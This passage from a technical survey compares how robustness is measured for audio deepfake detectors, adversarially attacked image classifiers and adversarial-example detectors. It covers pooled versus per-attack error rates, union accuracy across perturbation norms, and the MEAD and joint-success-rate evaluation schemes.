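The main ranking uses the minimum DCF, the value at the best threshold for each system, so the evaluator still chooses the threshold using the correct labels. The organisers also report the actual DCF, which uses the same threshold for everyone, set by the assumed costs and frequencies. It is meaningful only for calibrated scores, which measure how much more likely a recording is if it is genuine than if it is fake. In the open condition, where entrants could use outside training data, the winner had a minimum DCF of 0.075 and an actual DCF of 1.000. The runner-up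 and 12 others among the 34 submissions also had an actual DCF of 1.000. Many entrants had scaled their scores to lie between 0 and 1, entirely above the fixed threshold, so their detectors flagged no recordings as fake. The third-placed system had the lowest actual DCF, at 0.138.

A system can fail in this way and still tell real speech from fake. The winner's EER was 2.59%, and rescaling its scores without changing their order could lower its actual DCF. But someone has to rescale them before the attacks arrive, and doing so doesn't improve an entrant's minimum DCF. *AUDDT* (2025), a toolkit for testing audio deepfake detectors, similarly criticizes the EER as over-optimistic because evaluators find a new threshold for each test set.

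### Codecs as carriers

Speech usually reaches a detector through a codec, which compresses sound for a phone line or a file and can remove traces that would have revealed a fake. The 2015 recordings had no channel effects, which the organisers listed as a possible limitation. The 2021 challenge added telephone codecs in one task and media formats such as MP3 in another. According to *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?* (2026), the telephone task had seven conditions with 25,938 recordings each, so no channel dominates a pooled result.

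The final test in ASVspoof 5 has sixteen attacks. It includes uncompressed sound and eleven compression conditions, some of which use Encodec, a codec based on a neural network. The organisers passed each recording through only one condition, so nobody can calculate a union evasion rate across codecs.

*Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) reports a detector whose results on ASVspoof 5 vary more by attack than by codec. Its pooled EER is 3.60%. Its EER ranges from 0.48% to 7.74% across attacks and from 2.88% to 4.48% across codecs, with the highest codec EER in the most compressed condition. The easiest and hardest attacks both come from ready-made voice-cloning programs, XTTS and YourTTS.

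The attack figures still use separate thresholds. The pooled threshold blocks 3.60% of genuine recordings, while YourTTS's own threshold blocks 7.74% and lets through the same percentage of YourTTS fakes. The pooled threshold is more lenient, so at least 7.74% of YourTTS fakes would pass it. Some combination of attack and codec could also be much worse than either set of figures shows, because each codec's rate mixes all the attacks and each attack's rate mixes all the codecs.

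*XMUspeech Systems for the ASVspoof 5 Challenge* (2025) found two other attacks hardest for its detector in the closed condition, where entrants could train only on the challenge's own data. One used MaryTTS, the same software that produced S10 in 2015. Both attacks were much less of a threat in the open condition, but the same low-bitrate telephone codec was the hardest in both conditions. An evaluator can't identify the worst attack in advance and test only that one.

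### Pooling still depends on the mix of attacks

Pooling fixes the threshold problem but weights each attack by its share of the test set. In the worked example, if only 10% of the fakes come from attack 2, the pooled EER falls from 13.3% to 3.6%, and attack 2 passes 36.4% of the time at the chosen threshold. If 90% come from attack 2, the pooled EER is 18.9% and attack 2 passes 21.1% of the time. The detector and the attacks are the same in both cases. Making the dangerous attack rarer in the test lowers the pooled EER and moves the threshold to a value where that attack succeeds more often.

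A pooled EER also limits how often any single attack can evade detection. At the pooled threshold, an attack's evasion rate cannot exceed the pooled EER divided by that attack's share of the fakes. The sixteen attacks in ASVspoof 5 have about 34,000 recordings each, according to *What You Train Is What You Get* (2026), so each makes up roughly a sixteenth of the fakes. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), a vendor's paper about its own product, claims a pooled EER of 0.14% on this test. If that is right, no single attack evades detection more than about 2.2% of the time at that threshold.

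The winner's pooled EER in the 2017 results doesn't show how well it detected the hardest attacks. The organisers sorted the replay attacks into six groups by how well the better entrants had detected them. The hardest group, made with high-quality playback and recording equipment, had 365 of the 12,008 fakes, or 3%. The winner's pooled EER of 6.73% means that about 808 fakes got through, more than twice the size of that group, so the winner could have had the same pooled EER whether it caught most of the high-quality replays or none of them.

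Kwok, Yip and colleagues (2025), in *Bona fide Cross Testing Reveals Weak Spot in Audio Deepfake Detection Systems*, object to pooling because large groups outweigh small ones. They tested three detectors on 164 speech synthesisers and nine kinds of genuine speech, and calculated a separate equal error rate (EER) for every pair. When each synthesiser's EER was averaged over the nine kinds of genuine speech, the mean across synthesisers was 8% to 11%, depending on the detector, but the highest was 64% to 87%. An EER above 50% means that the detector tends to rate the fakes as more genuine than the real recordings. Calculating every pair separately stops large groups from outweighing small ones, but it also gives every pair its own threshold, which is the flaw that pooling was meant to remove.

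Both methods remain in use. *Graph Attention Design Choices Matter* (2026) ranks detectors by the unweighted mean of five EERs, one per dataset. *Speech DF Arena* (2025), a public leaderboard, also pools the scores from all its datasets under one threshold, and *Speaker-Invariant Representation Learning for Spoofing Detection via Gradient Reversal* (2026) uses that pooled EER over nine datasets as its main measure. Those nine include the 2019 challenge data and the 2021 media-format task. Kwok and colleagues count about 64,000 fakes in the first and 519,000 in the second, so if the full sets were used, the second would weigh about eight times as much in the pooled EER.

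An evaluator can avoid both problems by setting one threshold using only genuine speech and reporting each attack's evasion rate at that threshold, as NIST did for faces. In the worked example, a threshold that blocks 5% of genuine speakers stops attack 1 completely and lets through 35% of attack 2, regardless of how many recordings of each the test contains.

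## Image classifiers attacked with several kinds of perturbation

In image classification, the union across attacks is a common headline figure, and it is easier to obtain than for faces or speech. A classifier that sorts pictures into ten classes picks the class with the highest score, so it needs no threshold. The attacks are programs that alter a stored picture, so an evaluator can run all of them on the same picture.

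Most of these classifiers name what a picture shows rather than screen for malicious input. An attack succeeds if a small change to the picture makes the classifier name the wrong thing. The item is the image, and each kind of change is a cell.

### Limits on the size of a change

A perturbation is the change that an attacker makes to an image. Evaluators have to limit its size, since an attacker with no limit could replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels per image and three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. If $\delta_i$ is the change to the $i$-th number, the three usual measures of size, called norms, are

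$$L_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad L_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad L_1 = \sum_i |\delta_i|.$$

The L∞ ("L-infinity") norm is the largest change to any one value, and the L1 norm is the sum of all the changes. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and changed images, treating each as a point in space. The table shows how much change the standard CIFAR-10 limits allow, measured in the 255 steps of brightness between black and full colour.

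| Norm | Limit | If the attacker changes few values | If the attacker changes all values equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 8/255 | 8 steps each | 8 steps each |
| L2 | 0.5 | one value by 127 steps | 2.3 steps each |
| L1 | 12 | twelve values by all 255 steps | 1 step each |

An L∞ attack can spread faint grain over the whole picture but can't make any one spot stand out. That grain would have an L1 norm of about 96, eight times the limit for an L1 attack, which can instead add a few conspicuous specks.

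A person still sees the same object when a picture is rotated by up to 30 degrees or shifted by up to three pixels. But these changes alter many of the pixel values, some by a lot, so they would break all three limits.

### An image counts only if every attack fails

Robust accuracy is the percentage of images that a classifier labels correctly no matter which permitted change the attacker makes. Images it mislabels without any attack also count as failures. The error rate under attack is 100% minus the robust accuracy.

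Nobody can try every permitted change, so evaluators use search programs. Most follow the gradient, which measures how a slight change to each pixel value affects the classifier's error. Any one program can get stuck, so *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) combines four of them into a package called AutoAttack. APGD-CE and APGD-DLR are versions of one gradient search that measure error differently. FAB looks for the smallest change that causes a mistake, and Square makes random changes and needs only the classifier's scores.

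Under the union rule, an image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. The robust accuracy can therefore be lower than the lowest accuracy under any single attack. The table shows this for four of the tested CIFAR-10 classifiers, each named after the first author of its paper.

| Classifier | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | FAB | Square | Lowest of the four | All four, per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
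| Jang | 37.76% | 34.96% | 35.50% | 44.33% | 34.96% | **34.95%** |
| Kim | 56.64% | 35.93% | 35.41% | 61.30% | **35.41%** | 34.22% |
| Wang | 69.62% | 29.73% | 29.10% | 66.77% | 29.10% | 26.93% |
| Xiao | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

The Wang classifier correctly classifies 2,910 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images under the FAB attack. The other attacks cause it to misclassify 217 of those, which leaves 2,693. Reporting the lowest accuracy under any single attack, instead of counting only the images classified correctly under all four, can also reverse a ranking. The Kim classifier has a higher lowest single accuracy than Jang's but a lower accuracy under all four attacks combined, because the attacks fool Kim's on different images and Jang's on nearly the same ones.

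The gap is usually small, under half a percentage point for 39 of the 46 classifiers in the main comparison. A larger benefit of using four programs is that one alone may fail badly. FAB, for example, left the Xiao classifier's accuracy at 79.28%, the same as without any attack. For 48 of 49 classifiers, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the developers had published. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 classifiers and more than 30 for eight.

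The *secmlt.adv.evasion.aggregators package* in SecML-Torch, a library for testing classifiers, keeps the worst result for each image across several attacks. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports accuracy based on each image's worst result as "ensemble accuracy", alongside the accuracy under each attack.

AutoAttack tests one norm at a time and counts an image as robust only if the classifier labels it correctly under every attack. Applying the same rule across norms gives the union accuracy, the share of images classified correctly under every attack of every type.

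### Training one classifier against two types

The most popular defence is adversarial training, in which the developer trains the classifier on attacked images with their correct labels. A classifier trained against one type of perturbation often remains weak against others. Tramèr and Boneh tested how well a single classifier can resist several types.

They first prove that robustness to one type of perturbation can conflict with robustness to another. Suppose an input contains one strong clue to its class and many faint clues that are reliable only when taken together. L∞ noise can reverse all the faint clues, since each needs only a tiny change, but it is too weak to reverse the strong one. An L1 attack can reverse the strong clue by concentrating all its change there, but its limit on total change is too small to reverse all the faint ones. For suitable limits on the two attacks, no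 classifier of such inputs can have an average error below 50% across them, and always giving the same answer already achieves 50%. They prove a similar but slightly weaker result for L∞ noise and rotations. The proofs only suggest what to expect with real photographs, which are more complicated.

Tramèr and Boneh train classifiers with one strategy for each of their measures. The "avg" strategy, which matches the average, trains on attacked versions of every type. The "max" strategy, which matches the union, trains only on the version of each image that gives the classifier the largest error. The table shows the results on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10. "Rotations" includes shifts.

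| Trained against | MNIST, L∞ and rotations: average | Union | CIFAR-10, L∞ and L1: average | Union | CIFAR-10, L∞ and rotations: average | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ only | 45.8% | 0.2% | 44.9% | 16.4% | 40.0% | 8.7% |
| The other type only | 47.3% | 0.0% | 60.0% | 53.1% | 41.3% | 0.0% |
| Both, "avg" | 87.3% | 82.9% | 62.5% | 59.4% | **73.0%** | 65.2% |
| Both, "max" | **87.6%** | **83.8%** | **64.1%** | **61.1%** | 72.4% | **65.7%** |

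A digit classifier trained only against L∞ noise has an average accuracy of 45.8% across attacks, but rotations fool it almost every time. An attacker who can choose the type of perturbation will therefore almost always succeed.

Training against both types helps a great deal, at some cost. Separate digit classifiers reached 91.4% against L∞ noise and 94.6% against rotations. One classifier that matched both, and failed on the same images under both, would have a union accuracy of 91.4%, compared with the 83.8% that Tramèr and Boneh achieved. For L∞ and L1 on CIFAR-10, the ideal was 66.2% and the result 61.1%. (Dai and colleagues later built a whole score on comparisons with the best result for each attack.)

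The ranking of the two strategies changes only in the last pair of columns, where "avg" training has the better average and "max" training has the better union. Both margins are under a point on 1,000 test images, which is too small a difference to rank the strategies.

Tramèr and Boneh trained a digit classifier against L1, L2 and L∞ attacks together, but its union accuracy was only about 50%, which is surprisingly low for such easy data. Part of the cause was gradient masking, which leaves a gradient search with no slope to follow. The classifier had learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold. Most of a digit image is black, and L∞ noise can't lift a black pixel over the threshold. An L1 or L2 attack can, but a gradient search misses this because a slight change to a black pixel has no effect. Attacks that don't use gradients exposed the weakness. An evaluator who ran only gradient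 searches would have overestimated the classifier's accuracy against L1 and L2 attacks, and therefore its union accuracy.

### Three norms and three training methods

Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, adopted the two strategies under the names AVG and MAX and added a third, multi steepest descent (MSD). MAX runs a complete attack for each norm and picks the worst result, while MSD runs a single attack that can switch between norms. At each step, MSD computes one move under each norm, cuts each move back to that norm's limit, and continues from the one that raises the classifier's error most.

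They trained classifiers with each method and attacked them under all three norms, using both gradient-based and gradient-free searches. The averages in the table are calculated from their figures.

| | MNIST: MAX | AVG | MSD | CIFAR-10: MAX | AVG | MSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 98.6% | 99.1% | 98.3% | 81.0% | 84.6% | 81.1% |
| L∞ | 51.0% | 65.2% | 62.7% | 44.9% | 42.5% | 48.0% |
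| L2 | 61.9% | 60.1% | 67.9% | 61.7% | 65.0% | 64.3% |
| L1 | 52.6% | 39.2% | 65.0% | 39.4% | 54.0% | 53.0% |
| **Average of the norms** | 55.2% | 54.8% | 65.2% | 48.7% | 53.8% | 55.1% |
| **Union** | 42.1% | 34.9% | 58.4% | 34.9% | 40.6% | 47.0% |

Neither average accuracy nor accuracy under the worst norm is a dependable substitute for union accuracy. On MNIST, MAX and AVG have nearly the same average accuracy, but their union accuracies differ by seven points. On CIFAR-10, MSD leads AVG by only 1.3 points in average accuracy but by 6.4 in union accuracy. Worst-norm and union accuracy are one point apart for MSD on CIFAR-10, but nearly nine points apart for MAX on MNIST.

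MAX has the higher union accuracy on MNIST, and AVG has the higher one on CIFAR-10. Maini and colleagues attribute this difference to the training, which often settled on a poor balance between the norms. In a lighter test on MNIST, only 10% of the MAX settings they tried gave a union accuracy above 40%, while about 40% of the MSD settings exceeded 50%.

### Later results, and the limits behind them

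MSD later lost its lead on CIFAR-10. *RAMP* (Jiang and Singh, 2024) compares several methods, all on ResNet-18, using AutoAttack and the standard limits. Its figures for the older methods come from Croce and Hein (2022). Each figure is a mean over five training runs.

| Method | No attack | Union |
|---|---|---|
| AVG | 84.6% | 40.1% ± 0.8 |
| E-AT | 82.2% | 42.4% ± 0.6 |
| MSD | 81.1% | 43.9% ± 0.8 |
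| MAX | 80.4% | 44.0% ± 0.7 |
| RAMP | 81.2% | 44.6% ± 0.6 |

MAX was 12 points behind MSD in 2020 but is now level with it, so MSD's earlier lead probably had more to do with how well Maini and colleagues trained MAX than with MSD itself. E-AT saves time by using only L1 and L∞ attacks, one at a time and chosen at random.

RAMP also focuses on L1 and L∞, the two norms that conflict most at these limits. It attacks each training image under both norms. If the classifier gets the L∞ version right, RAMP penalises it for responding differently to the L1 version. RAMP also mixes in ordinary training on unaltered images, keeping only the part of those updates that points in the same direction as the updates from adversarial training.

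The gain over MAX is 0.6 points, about as large as the variation between runs. Starting from a far bigger network that other researchers had trained on extra data produced a much larger gain. Jiang and Singh fine-tuned this network and reached a union accuracy of 53.3% on CIFAR-10. E-AT reached 51.6% from the same network, nine points more than from the small one.

Two papers from 2026 report further gains, but in different settings, so neither supersedes the 53.3% result. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) uses several specialised subnetworks and reaches a union accuracy of 18.23% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, compared with 15.21% for MSD. On ImageNet-100, which has larger photographs, it reaches 39.65%, compared with 35.84% for MSD. *S2O* (2026) adds a training term to RAMP and reports 59.9% on CIFAR-10, compared with 59.1% for RAMP alone, but with an L∞ limit of 2/255, a quarter of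 the standard one. With the standard L∞ limit and an L2 limit three times the usual size, S2O reached 37.5% and RAMP alone reached 37.1%.

RAMP's union accuracy on a ResNet-18 is 59%, 45% or 37%, depending on the perturbation limits. Tramèr and Boneh's 61.1% for L∞ and L1 isn't comparable with any of these, since they used smaller limits for both norms and left out L2. The limits also affect comparisons between methods. MAX's lead over E-AT grows from one percentage point with the small L∞ limit to ten with the large L2 limit, because E-AT never trains on L2 attacks.

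Even under one norm, the ranking of classifiers may change with the size of the perturbation. Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers with AutoAttack at ten sizes of L2 perturbation, and 17 of them moved by at least five places. One of the 20 was a classifier that Maini and colleagues had trained against all three norms. At the standard L2 limit its accuracy was 58.9%, well below the 71.1% of a classifier trained only against L∞, but at larger sizes it was more accurate than that classifier. Its accuracy under L∞ was 35.5%, so its union accuracy can't be higher. Maini and colleagues had measured 42.5% to 48.0% under L∞ for their three methods, with weaker attacks and a slightly smaller limit.

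### Splitting one budget between two types

Tramèr and Boneh call the combined attack that greatly reduced their digit classifier's accuracy an affine attack. The attacker uses a share $\beta$ of the limit for one type of perturbation and $1 - \beta$ of the limit for the other, so the overall limit is no larger than before. With $\beta$ at one half, the attacker could rotate the image by up to 15 degrees, shift it by up to 1.5 pixels, and add L∞ noise at half strength. The table shows the accuracy of the classifiers trained with the "max" strategy.

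| Images and types | Attacker picks one type per image | Attacker may mix types |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L∞ and rotations | 83.8% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ and rotations | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ and L1 | 61.1% | 58.0% |

On the digits, mixing noise and rotation cuts the number of surviving images by a quarter. The images lost had withstood full-strength noise and full rotations separately, so an image that survives every separate attack may still fail against a combination. Tramèr and Boneh tried random rotations, ran a noise attack on each and kept the worst result. A more thorough search might have broken more images, so the true survival figures may be even lower.

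Mixing L∞ with L1 gains the attacker much less, which fits another of their proofs. A linear classifier adds up weighted pixel values, so the harm done by noise is proportional to its size. If full-strength L∞ noise lowers the score for the correct class by $D_\infty$ and full-strength L1 noise lowers it by $D_1$, a mixture lowers it by

$$\beta D_\infty + (1-\beta) D_1 \;\le\; \max(D_\infty, D_1).$$

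Against a linear classifier, using the whole budget on the stronger type of perturbation works at least as well as splitting it between two types. Roughly the same holds for neural networks, which are often close to linear for small changes. Rotation is different because its harm isn't proportional to its angle. A small rotation may already move an important detail out of place, which leaves most of the budget for noise. Because the effect of combining types varies so much between pairs, each combined attack needs its own column in the results table.

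### What averaging has in its favour

Training on the average over attacks (AVG) lowers accuracy on unaltered images less than training on the worst attack (MAX). In Jiang and Singh's comparison, the figures are 84.6% for AVG and 80.4% for MAX, though MAX is 3.9 points better on the union. They attribute MAX's lower accuracy to its training data, since the worst attacked versions differ most from unaltered images.

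AVG may be the better choice for a service that attackers rarely target. If 100 of every 10,000 images come from an attacker who picks the worst norm, AVG makes about 416 fewer mistakes than MAX on the 9,900 ordinary images and about four more on the attacked ones. MAX is then the better choice only if a mistake on an attacked image does more than about 100 times as much harm as one on an ordinary image. That could well be true of a filter that guards something valuable, but it is unlikely for a program that sorts holiday photographs.

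AVG should also give a smoother training signal because it trains on every type of attack for every image. MAX uses only the worst type for each image, so an image's contribution can jump when a different type becomes the worst. In practice, however, Maini and colleagues found AVG even more sensitive to its settings than MAX on MNIST.

These are reasons to train on an average, but a developer who does so can still report the union. Accuracy on unaltered images belongs next to the union, and an average over attacks doesn't include it. The trade-off between union accuracy and accuracy on unaltered images isn't fixed. With a milder setting, RAMP matched MAX's union accuracy of 44.0% and classified 82.1% of unaltered images correctly, 1.7 points more than MAX.

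A classifier's average accuracy across attacks can hide complete failure on one of them. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten published classifiers under several norms and found that average accuracy was 11.2 points above worst-case accuracy. Jiang and Singh found a larger gap when they tested seven classifiers on six kinds of change that were new to most of them, including artificial fog, artificial snow and distortions from image compression. The averages range from 42.7% to 50.9%, but the union accuracies range from 0% to 26.1%. The lowest-scoring classifier, which was built to cope with natural damage to images, classifies 74.5% of the foggy images correctly and none of the compressed ones, yet its average is 42.7%.

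Union accuracy is also far below accuracy on the worst single perturbation type. RAMP's lowest accuracy on any of the six types is 40.2%, but its union accuracy is 26.1%. Fog and compression have less in common than the three norms do, and each causes errors on images that the classifier gets right under the other.

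## MEAD: detectors that must catch every attack on the same image

A developer who doesn't want to retrain an image classifier can add a detector, a second program that flags pictures with signs of tampering before anyone relies on the classifier's answer. The attacker then has to fool both programs with the same picture, which changes what counts as a successful attack and which pictures belong in the evasion rate.

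Granese, Picot and colleagues (2022) object in *MEAD* that researchers usually test attack detectors against one known kind of attack, which can overstate a detector's performance and bias comparisons. Their testing framework, MEAD, attacks each image in several ways and gives the detector credit only if it flags every version that fools the classifier. AutoAttack uses the same per-image rule for classifiers.

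### How MEAD scores a detector

The evaluator first applies a collection of attacks to each original image. Each attack has a search method, a limit on how much the image can change, and an objective, which is the quantity the search is designed to increase. The usual objective is adversarial cross-entropy (ACE), the classifier's error on the correct label. Granese and colleagues add three more objectives. Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence and Fisher-Rao distance both measure how far the classifier's predicted probabilities have moved from those for the original image. Gini impurity is highest when the classifier spreads its probability evenly over all classes, so this objective pushes the classifier toward maximum uncertainty.

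The choice of objective affects how easy the altered images are to detect. ACE tends to push an image far into the region of a wrong class, while Gini leaves it near the border between classes, where ambiguous natural images also lie. In a toy test with 600 points in two classes, the accuracy of a detector trained on ACE attacks fell from 71% to 62% when the attacker switched to Gini. A detector trained on Gini attacks fell from 87% to 63% when the attacker switched to ACE.

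The evaluator then runs every altered image through the classifier and discards those the classifier still labels correctly, since a detector makes no mistake by passing them. The detector scores the remaining versions. At a given threshold, an image counts as detected if the detector flags every remaining version of it, and as missed otherwise.

Write $F_i$ for the set of attacks that fool the classifier on image $i$, and let $s_{ij}$ be 1 if the detector misses version $j$ of that image. Then

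$$\text{miss rate} = \frac{\sum_{i:\,F_i \neq \emptyset}\; \max_{j \in F_i} s_{ij}}{\text{number of images with } F_i \neq \emptyset}.$$

This is a union evasion rate, but only over the images on which at least one attack fooled the classifier. (The formula in the paper, read literally, counts an image as detected only if every attack on it fooled the classifier. The paper's description and its discussion of the results follow the rule given here.)

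Granese and colleagues summarise the results over all thresholds with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the share of attacks caught against the FPR as the threshold varies. AUROC is the probability that the detector gives a random attacked image a higher suspicion score than a random natural one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 100%, and guessing gives 50%. Below 50%, the detector tends to score natural images higher than attacked ones. Under MEAD, each attacked image gets the lowest score among its remaining versions. If four versions score 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.3, the image scores 0.3.

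### Five detectors on two sets of images

Granese and colleagues tested three detectors that learn from examples of attacked images and two that learn only from natural ones. The first three are:

- NSS (natural scene statistics), which checks statistical regularities of natural pictures that an alteration disturbs.
- KD-BU (kernel density and Bayesian uncertainty), which checks whether the classifier's internal representation of the image is unlike those of ordinary images, and how unsure the classifier is.
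- LID (local intrinsic dimensionality), which measures how the representations of similar images are arranged around it.

The other two are feature squeezing (FS) and MagNet. FS simplifies the picture and checks whether the classifier's prediction changes. MagNet reconstructs the picture from what it has learned about natural ones and measures the error. The attacks used to train NSS, KD-BU and LID all came from projected gradient descent (PGD), a gradient search, with an L∞ limit of about 8/255.

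The table compares the AUROC under MEAD with the AUROC when the attacker uses only ACE. The ACE columns are calculated from the published averages. The last column gives the FPR at the threshold that catches 95% of attacked images under MEAD.

| Detector | MNIST, ACE only | MNIST, MEAD | CIFAR-10, ACE only | CIFAR-10, MEAD | CIFAR-10, FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSS | 91.1% | 90.7% | 75.4% | **71.8%** | **66.1%** |
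| FS | 75.3% | 72.8% | **79.0%** | 66.4% | 73.6% |
| MagNet | **93.6%** | **93.4%** | 65.3% | 64.6% | 69.7% |
| LID | 88.1% | 85.4% | 76.8% | 64.0% | 81.8% |
| KD-BU | 59.7% | 51.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% | 95.2% |

On MNIST, the detectors rank the same whether the attacker uses one objective or four. On CIFAR-10, feature squeezing leads and NSS is third when the attacker uses only ACE, but NSS leads under MEAD. MagNet rises from last to third, mainly because the other detectors' performance drops more. None of the five would be much use on CIFAR-10 against this attacker, because even NSS would have to flag two-thirds of natural images to catch 95% of the attacked ones.

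The L1 attacks show most clearly what causes the losses, because they use the same search method and differ only in objective. Each figure is an average over seven size limits on CIFAR-10.

| Detector | ACE | KL | Gini | Fisher-Rao | All four (MEAD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSS | 67.4% | 67.1% | 67.8% | 67.6% | 62.9% |
| FS | 92.8% | 92.9% | 73.5% | 92.9% | 75.4% |
| MagNet | 49.8% | 49.7% | 50.1% | 49.1% | 49.6% |
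| LID | 69.6% | 69.4% | 88.9% | 69.1% | 50.8% |
| KD-BU | 70.0% | 70.0% | 74.3% | 69.8% | 50.9% |

Feature squeezing falls from 92.8% against ACE to 75.4% under MEAD. Gini accounts for the whole drop, so a test with Gini alone would have exposed the weakness just as well. LID and KD-BU, by contrast, each have an AUROC of at least 69% against every objective separately but only about 51% against the four together. If the same objective always produced the least suspicious version of an image, the joint figure would be close to the figure for that objective. It is about 18 points lower, so the objective that works best against these detectors must vary from image to image, which the separate results alone don't show.

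### Discarded attacks change the denominator

Feature squeezing scores 73.5% against Gini alone and 75.4% against Gini plus three other objectives, although an attacker with more options can't do worse. The score rises because the two figures cover different images. At the largest L1 limit, Gini fools the classifier on 70% of images and ACE on 95%. Images on which only ACE succeeds are missing from the Gini test but count under MEAD. Feature squeezing detects ACE attacks very well, with an AUROC of 99.0% at that limit, so these images raise its average.

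An invented example with 100 images shows the effect on miss rates. Attack P fools the classifier on 50 images, and Attack Q fools it on all 100. The detector misses 20 of the images altered by P. When Q alters those same 20 images, the detector misses 10 of them.

| | Classifier fooled | Detector also misses | Share of fooled images | Share of all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack P | 50 | 20 | 40% | 20% |
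| Attack Q | 100 | 10 | 10% | 10% |
| Either attack | 100 | 20 | 20% | 20% |

As a share of fooled images, the miss rate is 40% for P alone and 20% for the two attacks together. The combined rate is lower than P's because the two attacks don't fool the classifier on the same images. With all 100 images as the denominator, the combined rate is at least as high as P's, as usual.

The denominators in the real data vary widely. On CIFAR-10, at the smallest L1 limit, ACE fools the classifier on 45% of images and Fisher-Rao on 25%. On MNIST, the shares are 2% and 1%, so the AUROC at that limit covers only the few vulnerable digits. That AUROC has the same weight in the L1 average as the one at the largest limit, where ACE fools the classifier on 85% of images.

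This problem affects comparisons between attacks more than comparisons between detectors. All five detectors protect the same classifier, and the attacks don't use the detector to alter the images, so each test uses the same altered images for all five.

### A quarter of the score from one attack

MEAD requires a detector to catch every version of an image only within a single test, which covers one kind of limit at one size. Granese and colleagues then take an ordinary average of the test results within each of four groups, and average the results of the four groups.

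| Group | Tests | Attacked versions per image in each test | NSS | FS | MagNet | LID | KD-BU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 7 | 4 | 62.9% | 75.4% | 49.6% | 50.8% | 50.9% |
| L2 | 10 | 4 in seven tests, 1 in three | 64.0% | 74.9% | 50.9% | 63.5% | 59.0% |
| L∞ | 6 | 12 or 13 | 71.9% | 52.7% | 78.0% | 53.8% | 36.8% |
| Rotations and shifts | 1 | 1 | 88.5% | 62.7% | 79.9% | 88.0% | 65.4% |
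| **Mean of the four groups** | | | **71.8%** | 66.4% | 64.6% | 64.0% | 53.0% |
| **Mean without rotations and shifts** | | | 66.3% | **67.7%** | 59.5% | 56.0% | 48.9% |

(The NSS figures for L2 and L∞, and the last row, are calculated from other published figures.)

The evaluators made 134 attacked versions of each image. One version, made with rotations and shifts, forms its own group and has a quarter of the weight in the summary average. NSS does very well on that group, but without it feature squeezing has a higher average than NSS. The ranking therefore depends on the weight of a single attack, which a reader who took MEAD for a worst-case measure might not expect.

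The L∞ tests combine three or four search methods with four objectives, so the detector has to catch up to 13 versions of an image instead of four. Granese and colleagues say this is why L∞ attacks are harder to detect. That explanation fits the results for feature squeezing and KD-BU, but NSS and MagNet do better on L∞ than on L1 or L2. NSS was trained on L∞ attacks, and MagNet easily catches large L∞ changes. Even the L∞ results for a single objective cover three or four attacks on each image, all of which the detector must catch.

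NSS has the best average but fails badly on one test. Its AUROC averages about 90% on the four L∞ tests that use only PGD and two closely related gradient searches. It drops to 63.2% on a fifth test, which adds another gradient search, and to 9.4% on the sixth, which adds the gradient-free Square attack instead. No other detector scores below 29% on any CIFAR-10 test. If the five detectors were ranked by their worst test, feature squeezing would be first, at 46.5%, and NSS last.

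### Joint success: fooling the classifier and evading the detector

Counting over all images leads to a measure that other researchers call the joint success rate (JSR). Malinin and Gales (2019), in *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks*, define an attack as successful only if it both changes the classifier's prediction and evades the detector. If $f_i$ is 1 when the attack fools the classifier on image $i$, and $s_i(T)$ is 1 when the detector misses the altered image at threshold $T$, then

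$$\text{JSR}(T) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i \, s_i(T).$$

$N$ includes every test image, and a failed attack counts as 0 instead of dropping out.

The word "joint" can mislead here because MEAD combines several attacks on one image, while the JSR combines two conditions on one attack. An evaluator can combine the two measures by counting the images on which at least one attack both fools the classifier and evades the detector. The share of such images equals MEAD's miss rate multiplied by the share of images on which some attack fools the classifier.

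The two measures can move in opposite directions when the classifier improves. In the example with attacks P and Q, suppose a developer retrains the classifier to resist every attack except those on the 20 images that the detector misses. The miss rate among fooled images rises from 20% to 100%, while the share of all images on which the attacker succeeds remains 20%. MEAD's denominator is suitable for comparing detectors used with the same fixed classifier, but a buyer choosing between complete systems needs the attacker's success rate over all images.

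Malinin and Gales report the JSR at the threshold where it equals the share of natural images that the detector flags. This is a version of the equal error rate in which failed attacks count as caught. The JSR at this threshold is at most 50%, which an attacker reaches by always fooling the classifier when the detector does no better than chance. Their classifier, a Prior Network, estimates the uncertainty of its predictions. They train it to label attacked images correctly but with high uncertainty, so that the uncertainty can serve as the detector's score.

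The attacker in their test knows this and tries to change the label without changing the uncertainty. After 1,000 steps, the JSR on CIFAR-10 was 25% for the Prior Network and 50% for every other model tested, including an adversarially trained one. The Prior Network's advantage was smaller on CIFAR-100. A JSR of 25% at this threshold also means the detector flags a quarter of natural images, and the JSR at a more tolerable FPR would be higher.

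*A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) avoids this difficulty by first fixing the FPR, which sets the detector's threshold. It measures joint success at that threshold on images the classifier labels correctly before any attack, and reports 100% minus the result as the system's robust accuracy. An attacked image therefore counts as a success for the defence if the classifier still gets it right or the detector flags it, and rejected natural images don't lower the score.

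### Attackers who know the detector

MEAD's attackers have full access to the classifier in many of the attacks, but they don't know that a detector exists. Granese and colleagues acknowledge this limit and leave stronger attackers, who know about the detector, to future work. Yun and colleagues tested their detector against both kinds of attacker, and their results show why the limit matters.

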